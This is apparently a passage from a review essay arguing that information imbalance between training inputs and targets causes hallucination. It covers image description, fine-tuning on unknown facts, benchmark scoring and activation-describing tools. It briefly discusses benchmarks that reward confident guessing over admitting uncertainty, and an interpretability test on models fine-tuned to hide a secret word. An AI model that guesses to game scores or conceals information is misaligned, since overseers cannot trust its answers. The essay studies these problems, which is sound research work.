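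Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2023) found in *HallE-Control* that models which rarely went wrong on yes-or-no questions about objects still invented objects when asked for a detailed description. They varied the image resolution, the size of the language model, and the amount, quality and level of detail of the training descriptions. They concluded that models invent objects when the training descriptions mention finer details than the vision encoder can confirm. The model then learns to infer objects from context.

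Their remedy, which resembles Filippova's hallucination knob, lets the user choose between describing only the objects the model can confirm and adding objects it infers. The cautious setting reduced invented objects by 44% compared with LLaVA's 7-billion-parameter version while covering about as many real ones, so saying less doesn't explain the drop. But the knob changes more than the information balance of the training pairs, so the 44% reflects the effect of the whole method.

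*Less is More* (Yue, Zhang and Jin, 2024) examines a model's decision to end a description. Suppose a photograph contains ten objects and the model can make out six. If 90% of training descriptions continue past the sixth object, the model that best fits them also continues 90% of the time, and it then has to name something it cannot make out. As in the college example, likelihood training penalizes the faithful choice, which here is to stop, because it lowers the probability of the end marker wherever the target continues.

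"Less is More: Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination from an EOS Decision Perspective" found that models have some ability to stop at the right point, because they compare the text written so far with the image to assess whether the description is complete. Training on overly detailed descriptions interferes with this ability. The paper tested two remedies. The first still trains the model to stop where the target description ends, but no longer penalizes it for giving probability to the end marker before that point. The second filters out the training descriptions likely to do the most harm. Both reduced invented content without any new data.

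This supports the imbalance explanation well, because the filter changes only which descriptions the model learns from. It also shows why the damage depends on the task. A model writing a biography can stop before naming the college, but a request for a detailed description pushes it to continue beyond what it can detect in the image.

### Captions that say less than the picture

In vision-language research, *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) also uses "information imbalance", but for nearly the opposite problem, in which captions contain much less information than their images. For example, the caption "a dog on a beach" may leave out the dog's color, the weather and the people in the background.

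Schrodi and colleagues studied models such as CLIP, which do not write text. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for captions, which are trained to give matching images and captions similar embeddings, or lists of numbers. Such models show a modality gap, meaning that image and caption embeddings occupy separate regions even though training is meant to bring them together. They also show object bias, meaning that the embeddings reflect objects more strongly than attributes such as color. The researchers varied how much information the training images and captions shared, and found that the information imbalance between images and captions drives both effects.

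This imbalance is mostly harmless for a model that writes captions, since it teaches the model to omit things. But a model that generates pictures from captions has to invent the dog's color, because the color appears in the target picture but not in the caption.

Sparse captions could also contribute to unfaithful descriptions indirectly. Many vision-language models use an encoder trained the way CLIP was, and an encoder that learned mainly to match images with short captions may discard details that the model later needs for a longer description. The evidence for this is weak, however. Schrodi and colleagues found that object bias does not by itself make a model worse at recognizing attributes.

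### Language habits and weak attention

Many researchers blame invented image content on language habits. A model that has read a lot about kitchens may mention a refrigerator whether or not the photograph shows one. This can't explain the difference between Bannur's models, because both started from the same pretrained language model. With photographs, the two explanations are compatible. Imbalanced descriptions teach a model to keep adding details, and language habits help determine which objects it names.

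Weak attention to the image is a more serious rival explanation, but it works better for details that reach the language model and have too little influence there than for invented comparisons with earlier X-rays. Li and colleagues consider poor visual grounding the root cause of these comparisons, and support this with attention maps. But a model can't learn what last month's X-ray looked like by attending more to today's.

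In *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, Lu, Chu and colleagues (2025) studied models that reason about images in several steps. In early layers, attention can spread too thinly over the image, and in later layers the model's reasoning can drift from its earlier steps. The researchers amplified the relevant attention heads, the parts of a network that determine how much each token draws on the others. This raised accuracy by an average of 4.2 percentage points across five benchmarks, without retraining.

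Their own inspection suggests that this is only a partial explanation. Of 200 hallucinations, about 16% came from poor perception, 20% from faulty reasoning and 10% from both. Even if these groups don't overlap, more than half remain unexplained. The benchmarks also include many math problems, which have no long description to finish.

A newer study complicates the idea that models simply look at the image too little. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*, replaced the image or the text with noise and measured how much each head's output changed. From this they estimated how much visual and language information each head carried, and then calculated:

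visual share = visual information ÷ (visual information + language information)

When models hallucinated words, this share shifted in heads that combine both kinds of information. The number and strength of purely visual heads were not strongly related to hallucination. Pushing the share back toward a chosen value reduced hallucinations in several models, so the shift seems to contribute to the errors.

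Neither study changed the training pairs, so their results don't rule out imbalance as the cause of the shift. When a target names an object that the encoder can't resolve, the surrounding words are the best clue to it, and likelihood training should teach the model to rely on them. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on full descriptions and another on descriptions limited to what its encoder can resolve, then comparing the visual share in the two copies.

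## Language models fine-tuned on facts they do not know

A chatbot that answers a question from memory has no table or article to write from, so its facts have to come from pretraining, the long first stage of training in which it learns to predict ordinary text. Developers then fine-tune it on questions paired with good answers. For the imbalance argument, the input is the question together with whatever the model can recall about it, so the imbalance can return when a correct answer contains facts that its writer knew but the model does not.

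### Schulman's argument

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a lecture at UC Berkeley in April 2023 that fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know teaches it to hallucinate. According to The Decoder, he compared a pretrained model to a graph of linked facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads from the graph. When a training question asks for the genre of *Star Wars*, which the model already knows, the model learns to report what it knows. But if a question asks for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the model has never come across *Solo*, the same kind of training teaches it to give a title without knowing one. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, because a model with more knowledge had written those answers.

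Fine-tuning can also cause the opposite problem by teaching a model to withhold an answer it knows. Goldberg (2023) explains in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, a written version of Schulman's argument, that this happens when whoever wrote the target didn't know the answer and declined to give one. Developers can't easily avoid either problem because they have no list of what the model knows. Goldberg adds that a model trained on a fact it doesn't know can either memorize that one pair, which he considers harmless, or learn a general habit of making things up.

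Gao (2021) had already reached much the same conclusion in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, using essentially the mixture formula. Gao adds that a model can become overconfident even when it isn't missing any facts. For example, if the person it imitates is good at mental arithmetic and rarely uses a calculator, a model that is bad at arithmetic will learn to use one too rarely.

Some readers of Goldberg's post were not convinced. One pointed out that OpenAI had found that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, hallucinated less after supervised fine-tuning than it did either before that step or after reinforcement learning. Another asked why fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's weights, wouldn't teach it the new fact as pretraining does. Settling the question required an experiment that varied the number of unknown facts.

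### Sorting facts by what the model knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and questions based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. Before fine-tuning, they gave the model each question with ten different sets of four worked examples. They collected one greedy answer and 16 random samples for each set, for a total of 170 answers per question, and sorted the questions by the results.

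| Category | Answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Greedy answer always correct | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | Greedy answer sometimes correct | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | Only a random sample ever correct | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
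| Unknown | Never correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The model suggested Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas when asked about Benedict. It already made plausible guesses before any fine-tuning, at least when every worked example in the prompt included an answer.

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, removing the unknown examples made little difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had learned every example, and its accuracy on new questions was lower the more unknown facts the training set contained.

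A simple equation fits the results well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

If half of the training examples contain facts the model does not know, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about four percentage points. In the experiment, accuracy with such a training set fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

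The model also lost facts it had known well. When it was trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy on highly known test questions fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% at the end of training. When it was trained only on highly known facts, that accuracy fell only from 98.7% to 98.4%. Training on maybe-known facts gave the highest overall accuracy, apparently because it taught the model to use knowledge it was less sure of.

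Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model probably learned to produce answers without basing them on its knowledge. As evidence, they found that training on unfamiliar facts also made the model worse at answering seven kinds of question absent from the training set. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make it worse at naming the founders of companies.

The imbalance argument doesn't clearly predict this loss. A model that has learned to guess when it doesn't know the answer should still answer correctly when it does know. The models in these experiments answered every question, so a drop in accuracy can't show that they had become more willing to guess.

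In a smaller experiment in the same study, Gekhman and colleagues did test the model's willingness to guess. They took the training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". The table gives shares of all test questions, calculated from their figures.

| Targets for unknown questions | Training stopped | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
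|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | Early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| True answers | After 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | After 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

Changing the targets cut wrong answers by more than half, but it also lowered correct answers by four to seven points. The model had learned to decline by the early stopping point and lost known facts only later, as it memorized the unknown ones. The timing suggests that these are two separate effects.

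### What a model says when it has no idea

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied the first of these effects. They propose that a model learns one "blind guess" for everything unfamiliar. If it can't connect a question to its answer, it can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like:

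blind guess = the distribution P that minimizes Σ loss(P, target), summed over the unfamiliar training examples

With likelihood training, the best P assigns each target its frequency among those examples. This is the mixture formula for an input that gives no clue to the answer.

One experiment tested the idea with two Llama 2 models fine-tuned on multiple-choice exam questions. In the first model's training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second's, half were B and half were C. On familiar test questions, both models favored the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved toward an even spread and the second model's toward B and C.

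The next test used short trivia questions and three sets of targets:

| Targets in training | Answers to unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| True answers throughout | Mostly wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions | Mostly "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" targets, assigned at random | A mixture, much as for familiar questions |

The third model, a control, was trained on as many "I don't know" answers as the second but declined familiar and unfamiliar questions at about the same rate. Training a model on more refusals therefore isn't enough, because the refusals have to match the gaps in its knowledge. The result also confirms the other half of Schulman's argument, since training the model to decline questions it could answer made it withhold answers it knew.

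This is close to the test needed for the imbalance claim, because only the targets changed. The models' guesses followed the targets of the unfamiliar examples, even in which letters they chose. The explanation is simplest for questions a model knows nothing about, and Kang and colleagues leave open what happens when it knows a little.

They also extended the idea to long answers such as biographies, which are harder to relabel because they can mix familiar and unfamiliar details. For these they used reinforcement learning with a reward model, a second model that scores outputs by their estimated accuracy. The reward model also has to score claims it can't check, and how it scores them depends on its training texts. If a more knowledgeable model wrote those texts, many claims unfamiliar to the reward model come with high scores, so it learns to score such claims highly. It learns to give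 them low scores if the texts come from a copy of the model it is based on, because the unfamiliar claims in those texts are mostly wrong.

| Training method | True claims in biographies | True claims in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 47% | 45% |
| Reward model trained on GPT-3.5's texts | 53% | 54% |
| Reward model trained on its own base model's texts | 64% | 80% |

The texts produced by the last method contained at least as many true claims as the imitation model's, so the method did not improve accuracy just by making the texts less informative. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the imitation model invented a small yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy. The other model described short films featuring puppets, which is partly correct because the show did feature puppets.

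### Bergadena and the random identifiers

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) explains the loss of known facts differently. The paper counts an answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. It therefore measures forgetting and provides little evidence about guessing on questions the model could never answer.

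Kaplan and colleagues first repeated the earlier experiment with smaller open models. In the main version, they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other highly known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed near 96%.

They considered three explanations for the damage. In Schulman's behavior cloning account, the model learns to answer regardless of what it knows, so any unknown fact should do similar damage. If the cause is limited capacity, new facts push out old ones, so the damage should grow with the number of new facts. If the cause is interference, learning a fact disturbs other facts stored in similar ways, so the damage should depend on how much the new subjects resemble the old ones.

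To separate these, they taught the model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model fully learned sets of both kinds, ranging from a thousand to a million facts. Accuracy on known facts fell 39 points from its peak with a million name-like places, but no more than 4 points with any number of identifiers.

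They also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of an identifier. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of each kind were to those of real cities. The table shows the results for 10,000 facts of each kind.

| Invented place | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
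| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Whole name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simple model of memory explains why resemblance might matter. It treats each subject as a vector, called a key, that retrieves the stored answer. Learning a new fact changes the scores of possible answers for the old subjects too:

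change in an answer's score = learning rate × effect of the new fact on that answer × overlap between the new key and the old key

Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also makes it more likely to place Milan in Greece, because the keys for the two names overlap. An identifier's key overlaps less with Milan's, so the effect is weaker. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that newly learned answers become more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

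The theory is less successful at predicting how much is forgotten. In the theory, forgetting depends on the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with an old fact. A million identifiers did less harm than 10,000 names, but the theory would predict far more if the similarities in the table measured that overlap directly. Kaplan and colleagues present the theory as qualitative, and the similarities seem useful only for ranking the four kinds of name.

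The experiment is strong evidence against a simple shortage of capacity, since a million facts caused little forgetting when they looked unlike real ones. It is weaker evidence against behavior cloning, because a model can easily tell Loc_fcfb46ee from Milan. It could learn to answer questions about identifiers without using its knowledge, yet still use that knowledge for cities. Names that look more like real cities would then spread the habit further, which would also produce the pattern in the table. However, interference would explain why a model forgets where Milan is, while it is not obvious how behavior cloning would cause this.

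### Learning new facts without losing old ones

If interference causes the forgetting, a developer might prevent it by keeping the model's other answers stable while it learns. Kaplan and colleagues did this with self-distillation. They first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and froze a copy as the teacher. They then trained the model on both known and unknown facts with a combined loss:

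loss = ordinary loss on the targets + λ × KL(teacher's probabilities ‖ model's probabilities)

The second term, with λ set to 1, penalizes the model for moving away from the teacher's predictions on the training examples. The teacher receives the same input as the model, whereas in some other kinds of distillation the teacher receives more information.

Accuracy on known facts now fell by only about 2 points from its peak, compared with 15 in ordinary training, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. Penalties on changes to the weights themselves were much less effective. Training only the attention layers also works if a developer doesn't need the model to learn new facts. A model trained this way learned just 1% of the unknown facts and kept 93% accuracy on the known ones.

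Internal measurements fit the interference account. Kaplan and colleagues tracked how far the representations of real places shifted during training. The shift reached about 11% with ordinary training on name-like places, but stayed near 5% with either self-distillation or ordinary training on identifiers.

They also tried the remedies on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally.

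| Training on Alpaca | Preferred responses | Accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

The remedies also worked here, but there was less damage to repair because ordinary training lowered the model's accuracy by only 2.5 points. The damage in the main experiment came from repeatedly training the model on thousands of isolated facts, which is not how developers usually fine-tune a chatbot.

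### What the imbalance account still explains

Interference and imbalance mostly explain different errors. Interference explains why a model that knew where Milan is can get it wrong after learning about other places. It also shows that Goldberg was too optimistic about memorization. Imbalance explains how a model responds to a question it could never answer, and why that response changes when the targets change. Interference alone would not make Kang and colleagues' models choose B and C for unfamiliar questions, or decline to answer only when the "I don't know" targets had been assigned to questions the models could not answer.

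It is harder to tell why the harm in Gekhman's experiment spread to other kinds of question. In the equation for those questions, learning unknown facts had a coefficient of −3.0, compared with −8.3 for the kinds of question in the training set. Interference should have weaker effects on less related facts, so it could explain this difference. But the benefit of learning known facts shrank in almost the same proportion, from 7.3 to 3.2, so the other questions may have been less sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

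Self-distillation could help separate forgetting from guessing. It still trains the model to answer unknown questions, so it may prevent forgetting without reducing how often the model guesses. A researcher could start with a model that sometimes declines to answer, teach it unknown facts with and without self-distillation, and then ask it about subjects that appear in neither pretraining nor fine-tuning. If both versions guess equally often, guessing and forgetting have separate causes.

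Work cited by Gekhman and colleagues shows how the imbalance arises in practice. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a model either on responses from a pretrained model or on responses from a version of it that could look up documents. The responses written with access to documents made the fine-tuned model less factual, although one would expect them to be more accurate. To address this problem, Llama 3's developers aligned their fine-tuning examples with what the model had learned in pretraining.

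### Grading that rewards guesses

Matching the targets to the model's knowledge may not be enough if later training or testing rewards guesses. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that these rewards are why hallucinations survive the later stages of training, whatever caused them in pretraining, the stage to which the Kalai–Vempala bound applies. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty.

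Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might still rate it below a fair answer containing hallucinations. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their remedy rests on the same idea as the partial credit for abstaining that they proposed in 2026. Each question states a confidence threshold t, which sets the penalty for a wrong answer:

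expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here p is the model's chance of being right. Declining scores zero, so answering raises the expected score only when p is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 90%, for example, a wrong answer loses nine points. They want existing benchmarks to use this rule, because a few new hallucination tests would have little influence compared with the many that reward guessing.

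Kang and colleagues had already shown that the scoring rule can determine whether a model guesses. In their reinforcement learning experiments, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. When declining also lost 3 points, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When declining scored 0, it learned to decline. Under the second rule, answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the model has more than a 60% chance of being right. This kind of training does not use unknown answers as targets, so the scoring rule can sustain guessing without any information imbalance between inputs and targets.

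It is less certain that public benchmarks have this effect on commercial models. A benchmark measures a finished model, and developers can train with a different rule if they accept a lower score. Kalai and colleagues report no experiment in which changing a benchmark changed how often models guessed. Human graders may matter just as much. Schulman noted in his lecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right", and a confident guess can sound better than an admission of ignorance, whatever rules benchmarks use.

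A penalty for wrong answers can also make a model decline too often. Goldberg suggested a similar scoring scheme in 2023 but warned that it was hard to get right. Such scoring works only if the model can judge its own chance of being right, and Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models can do this reliably. Their three outcomes, correct, wrong and "I don't know", also suit a question with one short answer, such as a person's birthday, better than a request for a biography, where a model may know most of the facts and must decide which to leave out.

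## Verbal descriptions of a language model's activations

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. These vectors are the model's activations. Each has thousands of entries and reflects both the token and the text before it, because the model uses it to predict what comes next. Activations can therefore hold information that the model never puts into its answers, such as a guess about who the user is.

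Several new tools use a second language model trained to describe activations in words. The input is one or more vectors, and the target is a text about what they represent. People can't read vectors directly, so developers write the target from something else, usually the text that the first model was processing. This makes an information imbalance hard to avoid.

### Oracles that answer questions

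An activation oracle answers questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models on prompts that combine a question, such as whether a text is positive, with placeholder tokens that stand for activations. After the oracle's second layer, they add each recorded vector v to the oracle's own vector h at its placeholder, scaled to the same length:

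h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v ÷ ‖v‖

The oracles learned from about a million examples of three kinds. The first kind consists of questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, such as what tone it should take. The second consists of yes-or-no questions about a text. In the third, the oracle has to produce up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the ones whose activations it receives.

These oracles can find information that isn't written in any text. One test used models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without outputting it. The oracle identified the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations.

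However, the first and third kinds of example often require more information than the activations are likely to contain. If a person's name appeared 15 tokens earlier, the correct answer includes that name, even if it can't be recovered from the vector. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) think the answers to the questions about hidden instructions are often hard to retrieve from activations, so training on these questions may directly encourage guessing.

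### A summary of the whole text from one vector

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, released in May 2026, describe a model's activations without being given a question. The method, presented in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), uses two copies of the model being explained. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation vector into a short description. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the vector from that description.

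Training has two stages:

1. **Imitation.** The researchers cut texts off at random points and recorded the vector for the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 received all the text up to that point and wrote a summary of the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the vector, and the reconstructor learned to produce the vector from the summary.
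2. **Reinforcement learning.** The verbalizer writes its own descriptions and receives a higher reward the more closely the reconstructor's vector ĥ matches the original h. The reconstructor keeps learning from the same descriptions, and a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from its earlier behavior.

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

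FVE = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean vector)

A reconstructor that always produces the mean vector scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The imitation stage typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and Anthropic's finished autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8.

The first stage can be badly imbalanced. In one training example, the text describes a purge at the Korean court in 1519 and breaks off in the middle of the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Opus's summary includes the title's two earlier appearances, the date of the arrests (November 15, 1519), and two quoted section headings. The verbalizer has to produce all this from the vector for a fragment of a word. That vector very likely encodes how the word ends, and probably that the passage is about Korean history. But a language model can attend to earlier tokens directly, so copying the date and the headings into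 the latest vector would be of little use.

Here the mixture formula runs over the texts t that could have produced the vector:

p(summary | h) = Σ p(t | h) × p(summary | t)

The best possible imitator would be right about whatever those texts have in common, such as Korean history, and would guess wherever they differ.

The vector may be missing very little information in Shannon's sense, since two different texts will rarely produce exactly the same vector. But usable information is what matters, and the vector seems to hold little of it about names. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, tested three question-trained tools on one-sentence summaries of patients' cases. From the last token's vector, the tools identified the patient's sex at least 99% of the time but the patient's name at most 9% of the time.

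The prompt for Opus widens the gap further by asking what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of the text, so the targets also include Opus's guesses about another model's thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

### True themes and false details

The resulting descriptions are useful but unreliable. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the first Russian word appeared. These descriptions helped Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Other descriptions, however, contained made-up quotations and names.

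To see which claims were false, researchers ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, check each claim in its descriptions against that text. The text supported 64% of the claims about themes, but only 28% of those naming a person or thing and 24% of those giving a finer detail.

Most of the false claims were still related to the subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, the autoencoder's description mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the Korean title of the Annals. The passage did not refer to that work, but many similar passages would.

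*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives an example very similar to that of the linebacker and his college. The source text announces an event held by a Korean language program and mentions Cornell gift cards. The paper's autoencoder described a Korean language event but placed it at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago.

The mixture argument predicts this pattern of accurate themes and typical but wrong details. Repetition also helps identify the guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims recurring across neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per question on the secret-word test and kept an answer only if at least eight samples agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but left only 19.4% of the questions with an answer. Independent guesses tend to differ, while information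 the tool can read from the vector should come out the same each time. However, a very common guess would also pass this filter, just as greedy decoding produced Ohio State for every player.

These checks compare descriptions with the text, but the verbalizer's input is the vector. If the vector encoded the Annals, the mention of them was false about the text but faithful to the vector. A correct detail could also be a lucky guess. The error rates are therefore only a rough measure of unfaithfulness, and no similar check exists for claims about the model's internal reasoning, which are the ones auditors care about most.

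### Is the reconstruction reward to blame?

The second stage of training, which follows imitation, is also flawed because it rewards a description for helping to rebuild the vector, whether or not the description is true. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a text about the singer Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. In one description, an autoencoder gave his name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but the last two resemble "Grizzell", which may be enough to help the reconstructor.

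Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how much false claims contribute by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim worsened the rebuilt vector more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with further training, although these results suggest it should have fallen. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the flat rate as a sign that reinforcement learning doesn't directly encourage false claims.

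Lek and colleagues got a different result in September 2026 when they repeated the training on three smaller open models. As reconstruction improved, an index of confabulation rose, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.96. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the index also counts writing defects and any two quantities that rise steadily during training will be correlated. But the share of unsupported claims also rose, by up to 11 percentage points.

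In a July 2026 experiment cited by Lek and colleagues, researchers changed the summaries used in the first stage. They trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on ordinary summaries by Claude, and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. Claude Opus 4.8 then scored the autoencoders' claims against 1,000 new texts, giving partial credit for partly true claims.

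| Summaries in the first stage | Claims judged true after the first stage | Claims judged true at the end | FVE after the first stage | FVE at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 7.6% | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Deliberately false | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.33 | 0.68 |

Reinforcement learning made the ordinary autoencoder less truthful, but nearly four-fifths of its claims were already false before that training began. Figures from Lek and colleagues suggest a similar split. In their repeated runs, 78% to 84% of claims were unsupported late in training, so at least about two-thirds must have been unsupported when the first stage ended. In these small models, imitation seems to cause most of the false claims, and the reward adds more.

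The second row shows that an autoencoder can rebuild vectors almost as well from descriptions that are nearly all false, so the reward requires little accuracy. However, Claude almost always quoted the final words of the text correctly in the false summaries. In a side experiment, an autoencoder trained only on the last part of each summary, which describes those final words, reached an FVE of 0.67, so that part apparently contains most of what the reconstructor needs. This fits the idea that the vector encodes much about the end of the text and little about earlier details, although a detail could matter to the model and still account for little of the variance.

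Reinforcement learning can remove some unwanted patterns from the descriptions. When the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every summary, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. Because it was always the same, it couldn't help distinguish one vector from another, and it took up space in a short description. A false detail that varies with the subject can carry some information, so removing it improves the reward less.

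The flat rate at Anthropic and the rising rates elsewhere may both be correct, since Anthropic used larger models and different judges and training data. Its Opus 4.6 autoencoder reconstructed vectors less well than the small Qwen one (an FVE of 0.61 compared with 0.70), but its descriptions were far more truthful.

It is still unclear how many of the first-stage errors come from imbalance and how many from a verbalizer that has not learned to read vectors well. This could be tested directly by rewriting the summaries to omit details that a separate tool can't recover from the vector, then repeating the same training. If imbalance is the main cause, the new verbalizer should name far fewer wrong universities at the end of the first stage, before any reward could affect it.

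### A reward for narrowing the possibilities

Lek and colleagues changed the reward and left the first-stage summaries alone. They start from a blind spot in the usual reward. A description usually fits many vectors, and the reconstructor has to choose one. If all vectors have length 1, its lowest possible expected error is:

2 − 2 × ‖μ‖

Here μ is the average of the vectors that fit the description, and the description affects the expected error only through μ. Suppose the vector is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The average is zero and the expected error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but right and left also average to zero, so the expected error is still 2 and the verbalizer gets no extra reward for the information.

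Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the vector:

x = a × h + b × noise, with a² + b² = 1

The reconstructor has to infer the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the word "horizontal" shows that the original vector points right, so the description now reduces the error. The reward sums this reduction over many noise levels, because a nearly clean copy already reveals the vector, and from pure noise the reconstructor can only predict the average.

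| Model explained | Unsupported claims, usual reward | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Text properties identified, usual reward | Text properties identified, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The last two columns give a separate model's accuracy at identifying properties of the text, such as its topic, from the description alone. Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as informative as the others and contained fewer unsupported claims.

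This is good evidence that the usual reward contributes to invented claims, since both versions began by imitating the same kind of summary. But changing the reward did not eliminate them. Flow-NLA mostly kept the share of unsupported claims near or below its already high level after the first stage. Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the runs may have affected the results.

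### Questions with answers in the activations

Bauer and colleagues changed the training targets, replacing the questions about hidden instructions with questions based on a model's own written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split each piece of reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on that part. The researchers then trained an oracle to answer the question from those activations.

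On a benchmark where chance scores 0, this change raised the oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.310, the largest gain from any single step. With all the changes, the oracle scored 0.435 and gave less vague answers.

The effect on hallucination is less clear. Hallucinations at first became more common with the new questions. Bauer and colleagues attribute this to more specific answers, which are easier for a judge to mark as false. As they added the other changes, the score for avoiding hallucination rose from 68.8% to 84.6%.

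Information imbalance could also explain the early increase. Sonnet could see the second part of the reasoning when it wrote the answers, and it could only guess whether the activations already contained them. Before a model works through a problem, its activations may not yet determine the next step. A stricter version would keep only the questions that some tool can reliably answer from the activations.

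### More layers and more positions

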